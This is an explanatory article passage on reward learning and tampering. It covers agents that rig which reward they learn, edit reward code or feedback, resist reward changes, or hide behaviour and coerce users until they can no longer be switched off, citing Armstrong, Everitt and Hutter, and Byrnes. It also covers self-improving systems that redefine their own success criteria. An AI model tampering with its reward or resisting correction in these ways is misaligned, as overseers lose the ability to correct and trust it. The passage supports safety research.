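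Collecting choices in rounds addresses the errors more directly. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, it slows over-optimization, but each round brings a smaller improvement than the last. New choices also correct only the faults that people notice. If someone prefers a flattering answer to a blunter one, the new choice reinforces the error.

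## Agents that can influence which reward they are given

New rounds of choices can correct a reward model because people react to what the agent does, but this also lets the agent influence the correction. If developers finish the reward function before training, the agent's behavior can't change it. An agent that learns its reward while acting on it can score well either by doing the task better or by prompting feedback that gives it an easier task.

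### A child who chooses which parent to ask

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, illustrate the problem with a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and treats the answer as final. The answer determines the child's reward function. The child can earn 10 points if the answer is "banker" but only 1 if it is "doctor", because becoming a doctor is harder.

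They assume that the agent maximizes its expected score under whichever reward function it has learned by the end:

$$V(\pi)=\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\sum_R P(R\mid h)\,R(h)$$

Here π is the policy, h is a complete history of actions and observations, and R(h) is the total reward that the function R gives h. P(R | h) is the probability that R is the right reward function, given h. An agent can raise V by producing a history that scores well under R, or one that makes it more probable that the right reward function is one that is easier to score well on.

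How far the child can steer the result depends on what it knows about its parents:

| What the child knows | Effect of choosing a parent | Learning process |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but it does not know on which career | None, since both give the same answer | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently | It can change the answer but not the odds | Influenceable but unriggable |
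| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | It decides the career | Riggable |

A learning process is *riggable* if the agent's choice of policy can change the average of the reward functions it expects to learn. It is *influenceable* if what the agent learns depends on its own actions and not only on facts about the environment. Every riggable process is influenceable, but an influenceable process may not be riggable, as the second row shows.

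In the third case, suppose that asking the mother costs 1 point, whatever the career:

| Parent asked | Score as a banker | Score as a doctor | Reward function learned | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | 9 | 0 | Banker | 9 |
| Father | 10 | 1 | Doctor | 1 |

Asking the father is better under both reward functions, but the child asks the mother because 9 points as a banker are more than 1 point as a doctor. It accepts a guaranteed loss under both reward functions to choose which one applies.

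Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent acting optimally under an unriggable process never incurs such a loss. A riggable process does not always lead to one. But for every riggable process, swapping the candidate reward functions for certain others, while keeping the learning rule the same, makes the best policy incur one.

### Learning a fixed fact

When a learning process is uninfluenceable, the environment settles the right reward function, and the agent's history is only evidence about the environment:

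$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h)$$

Here μ is one of the environments the agent might be in. The agent updates P(μ | h) by Bayes' rule as it observes more, but its actions cannot change P(R | μ). For example, if two parents agree on a career for their child, the child is either in a world where both say "banker" or in one where both say "doctor". The child can learn which world it is in by asking, but cannot change what the parents say.

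An unriggable process can still lead to very bad behavior. In another of Armstrong and colleagues' examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can choose to swap the reward for a white win with the reward for a black win, without swapping sides. Each reward has a 50% chance whether or not the agent swaps, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will swap, because it is then rewarded for making its own side lose, which is much easier than winning.

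Armstrong and colleagues also prove that every unriggable process has the same average rewards as some uninfluenceable one, if the set of possible environments is large enough. This is only partly reassuring, because the equivalent process may use odd reward functions. In the example with two independent parents, one such process assigns 1.5 times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward when both parents would say "banker".

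### Refusing to ask, and asking for nothing

Armstrong and colleagues trained such agents in a small grid containing money, which is worth 10 points to a banker, and a stethoscope, which is worth 1 point to a doctor. The agent loses 0.1 points with each move. It can ask either parent which career to pursue. The father is nearer, but the researchers defined the correct reward as the one the mother would name. A standard agent considers both careers equally likely until it asks a parent, then adopts the first answer it gets.

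| Answers the agent expects | What the standard agent does | Its correct score | Score of the corrected agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother to hear what it already knows | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer from each, with equal odds | Asks the father | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the second row, the agent knows it would learn the doctor reward if it asked. If it doesn't ask, it keeps a 50% weight on the banker reward, so it values the money at 5 points.

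The corrected agent learns from what the mother would say if the agent walked straight to her. Armstrong and colleagues explain this use of a counterfactual with an envelope. If an agent is told to maximize the reward that somebody will write in an envelope in an hour, it can write the reward itself. It gains nothing from writing its own if it is told instead to maximize the reward that somebody *would have written* if nobody had switched the agent on, because its own note is not evidence of what that person would have written.

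This remedy is hard to apply because the agent has to work out what people would have said in a situation that never happened, and its designers have to define terms such as "asking" and "parent" in advance. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. This conflicts with Leike and colleagues' advice to keep collecting feedback throughout training, since letting people correct the reward also gives the agent a way to steer it.

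### Tampering with code, feedback and inputs

The child in the example breaks nothing and deceives nobody. Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that interfere with the process that produces their reward. They distinguish this from exploiting a badly written reward, as OpenAI's boat did when it circled in the lagoon without altering how the game kept score. They describe three kinds of tampering:

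| What the agent tampers with | Example |
|---|---|
| The reward function | It changes the program that computes its reward |
| The feedback that trains the reward function | It stops the user from giving feedback, or manipulates the user into approving |
| The input to the reward function | It glues a picture in front of its camera, so that the task looks finished |

Rigging is closest to tampering with feedback, but an agent can also rig the result just by choosing whom to ask.

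Locks and encryption may protect a reward function from a weak agent, but Everitt and Hutter do not expect them to stop increasingly capable ones. They prefer to remove the agent's incentive to tamper. They draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and look for a path from the agent's action, through the reward process, to the total reward the agent maximizes. Each of their remedies changes the agent's objective to remove such a path. One remedy for feedback tampering is a counterfactual method like the one in the envelope example.

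To remove an agent's incentive to change its reward function, designers can have it score imagined futures with its current one. For example, an agent in a grid world gains 1 point for each diamond in a goal area and loses 1 for each rock, but it can step on a switch that makes each rock worth plus 1. Suppose it can bring in one diamond and two rocks. An ordinary agent flips the switch and collects 3 points. An agent that uses its current reward function scores this plan at 1 − 2 = −1, so it leaves the switch alone and brings in only the diamond. The method requires that the agent can compute the reward of a situation without visiting it.

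### Judging a new reward by the old one

An agent that judges every plan by its present reward will judge a proposed new reward the same way. Suppose the parcel robot earns 10 points per delivery, and the building manager proposes to subtract 20 points for each near-miss as well. The robot predicts a week under each reward function:

| | Deliveries | Near-misses | Score by present reward | Score by replacement |
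|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the present reward | 50 | 20 | 500 | 100 |
| Adopts the replacement | 40 | 2 | 400 | 360 |

The robot loses 100 points under its present reward if it accepts. It would accept a bonus for entering the lift if the bonus raised its deliveries to 55. An agent can therefore adopt a new reward that serves its present goal better, but it has no reason to adopt one that corrects the goal.

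Everitt and Hutter show that an agent's response to a possible change in its reward function depends on how it predicts its own future actions. If it predicts that it will act on the new reward after the change, it has an incentive to prevent the change. This incentive protects the reward function from accidents and hackers, but also from changes the designer wants to make.

Alternatively, the agent can plan as if all its later actions will serve its present reward function, even though they may not. It then has no incentive to change the reward function or to stop the designer from changing it. But Everitt and Hutter point out that it also has little reason to protect the function from damage or to keep its plans reversible. For example, an agent rewarded for making diamonds might start a diamond-making process that nobody can stop, even if it could predict that the user will want no more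 than a million diamonds.

Designers may not always deliberately choose between these two kinds of planning. Everitt and Hutter note that some standard learning algorithms may naturally account for future changes in reward, while others ignore them.

### An outside metric or an uncertain agent

If the choice between reward functions depends only on a fixed task metric, the robot's present reward no longer matters. Under a metric that subtracts 20 points per near-miss, the replacement would score 360 and the present reward 100. But the metric is then the goal that nothing can correct, and an agent that maximizes it has the same reason to protect it from the manager.

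Uncertainty works differently. Suppose the robot treats both reward functions as guesses about what the manager wants, and believes there is a 20% chance that near-misses matter as much as the replacement implies. At first, keeping the present reward has an expected value of

$$0.2\times 100+0.8\times 500=420$$

while adopting the replacement is worth 392. The manager then asks for the change. The robot thinks she would do this 90% of the time if near-misses matter and 10% of the time if they don't, so the probability that they matter rises to 69%. Keeping the present reward is now worth about 223 points and adopting the replacement about 372. The robot therefore accepts the change because her request is evidence about the goal it already has, which is to give her what she wants.

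The result depends on the robot's starting beliefs. If it had given near-misses only a 0.1% chance of mattering, her request would have raised this to 0.9%, and the robot would have kept its old reward. The robot also needs an accurate model of when she asks for changes, as in inverse reward design. Her request is good evidence only if the robot did not cause it. A robot that ignores this could talk her out of asking and then treat her silence as evidence that she approves of its reward.

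### Rewards from heart rates and exam results

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, propose letting agents' rewards change with experience. They argue that human ratings limit what agents can learn. For example, an expert who judges a cake recipe before anyone bakes it may reject one that is better than any the expert knows. They prefer *grounded* rewards, which measure what happens in the world and can include people's reactions, such as whether someone enjoyed eating the cake.

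No single measurement would let users direct an agent towards any goal they like. Silver and Sutton therefore suggest a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs a reward. If the user wants to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked. If the user wants to learn Spanish, it might use exam results. The user also reports how satisfied they are, and this feedback adjusts how the network selects and combines the measurements.

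The design is bi-level, like the searches for internal rewards, but its outer goal is the user's feedback. Silver and Sutton expect a little feedback to support much learning from the environment, because a person does not need to judge every attempt.

Silver and Sutton also see a safety benefit in adaptable rewards. Suppose an agent rewarded for making paperclips begins to use up resources that people need. With a fixed reward, it would continue, but an adaptable reward could change in response to signs of human concern before the damage becomes severe. Silver and Sutton compare this to the way people revise the goals they set each other when someone exploits them. They acknowledge that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment", and that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act alone for long periods.

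The preprint contains no experiment and does not specify the network's training data or update formula. It answers one objection to fixed rewards, that designers have to anticipate every situation, but it relies on people noticing problems and being able to correct them.

### Byrnes's objection

In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes (2025) argues that Silver and Sutton's plan would fail with powerful agents. Byrnes, who works on making reinforcement learning agents safe, agrees with them that powerful agents are coming.

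He first argues that a capable agent could exploit any of the suggested measurements. It could raise the step count by strapping the user's tracker to a paint shaker, or by forcing the user to exercise. It could improve a Spanish exam result by bribing the examiner. If the reward includes the user's satisfaction, the agent could coerce the user into reporting satisfaction.

Byrnes argues that adjusting the mixture does not solve this. He imagines a system that sets the weights on 100 real-world measurements in response to a user pressing "good" or "bad". If every possible mixture would lead a powerful agent to behave dangerously, no method of choosing among them would make the agent safe.

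Byrnes's second argument concerns correction by trial and error, which he expects to keep working for some time and to produce profitable products. But an agent that plans well enough will treat the developers' next correction as an obstacle. It may hide what it is doing until they can no longer switch it off. Silver and Sutton's paperclip agent would then show no sign of trouble while people could still change its reward.

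Byrnes adds that an agent's motives may differ from its reward function. Many reinforcement learning agents choose plans using a learned estimate of how good each outcome is, which can be wrong in new situations. The reward function corrects this estimate only after the agent has acted, which is too late if the plan was to edit the reward function. He compares this to people with an alcohol problem who take a drug that makes drinking unpleasant. They alter their own reward because they have learned to judge drinking as bad.

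In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver acknowledged that he did not claim to have the answers and that making such systems safe would take an enormous amount of research. He still expected an agent that understood people's distress to change its behavior when it began to cause distress. Byrnes replies that an agent rewarded for reducing signs of distress can suppress the signs without relieving the distress.

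A commenter on the post suggested that developers might have to solve reward hacking anyway to build extremely capable agents. Byrnes answered that ordinary debugging would probably fix the faults that developers can see, such as flagrant lying, so commercial pressure would not force them to find a deeper solution.

His claim that every mixture is dangerous rests on examples, not a proof, and it assumes an agent with the power to coerce people. A fitness program that can only send messages has few ways to do that. The objection to correction by trial and error is harder to answer. Silver and Sutton want users to change the reward while the agent runs, a kind of process that Armstrong and colleagues expect to be riggable. Silver and Sutton do not say whether the agent should plan with its present reward, the one it expects to have later, or its uncertainty about what the user wants. The agent's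 reason to resist or manipulate a correction depends on that choice.

### Systems that revise their own criteria

By 2026, researchers were building language-model systems that revise their own prompts, tools and sometimes the criteria they use to judge progress. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of such systems, explains that revising the criteria can be useful because a fixed test may become less informative as the agent improves. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) lists several systems that update their grading rubrics alongside the model they train.

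Revised criteria can be better than the originals. *SkillCoach* (2026) let a system rewrite its rubrics for judging how agents use their skills, then compared the rubrics with a reference written by people. The rubrics' coverage of the reference's key points rose from 71.56 to 83.70. The comparison excluded the agents' task success, so an agent could not make a rubric look better by passing more tests.

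Criteria that a system develops for itself can become meaningless without a fixed reference. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a system developed a metric for written reports while also improving its skills. When the researchers removed the fixed examples that anchored the metric, almost every report passed. A separate measure of skill still rose, so anyone who looked only at that measure would have missed the failure.

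Pu and colleagues' definition of alignment allows people to authorize changes to a system's goals, but rules out "a unilateral redefinition of success by the improver". They recommend testing each new version by criteria that the system cannot edit, and distinguishing changes that people approved from those that arose without approval.

Developers might hope to automate the approval with a program that accepts only real improvements. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove that no such program can be right about every possible update. Suppose the present agent outputs 0, and a better one would output 1. Somebody proposes an agent that first runs the approval program on itself:

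- If the program approves it, it outputs 0, so the program has accepted something that is no better.
- If the program rejects it, it outputs 1, so the program has rejected an improvement.

The result also holds for programs that decide partly at random and may be wrong up to a third of the time. It still allows a program that rejects whatever it cannot check, but such a program will miss some improvements.

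Moser and colleagues show that a program can do better if it considers only a limited number of proposals and tests each for a limited time. It can then find an improvement whenever the proposals include one, but only as measured by the limited test. They construct a series of updates that each raise the test score and lower the true score. For example, a test that covers only the parcel robot's first hour could approve a series of changes that each improve its work in that hour but worsen it for the rest of the day.

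Changing a reward can also undermine safeguards that worked before. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) warns that an updated robot may enter situations that its monitors and recovery routines were not built to handle. Designers who assumed that high scores mean safe behaviour have to recheck that assumption whenever the reward or the judge changes. The paper suggests protected tests and audits of cases where judges disagree. These audits may miss errors that the judges share, such as those from a faulty sensor.

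An agent that can edit how it learns might also become harder to correct, even if it leaves its reward unchanged. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that changes that improve an agent's current performance can make it less able to learn from later feedback. People could still correct the agent, but it might no longer apply those corrections to new situations. Pu and colleagues found little evidence on how systems behave after they have revised their own improvement procedures many times. Most of the experiments they compare tested whether such systems became more capable, and few also tested whether people could still correct them.
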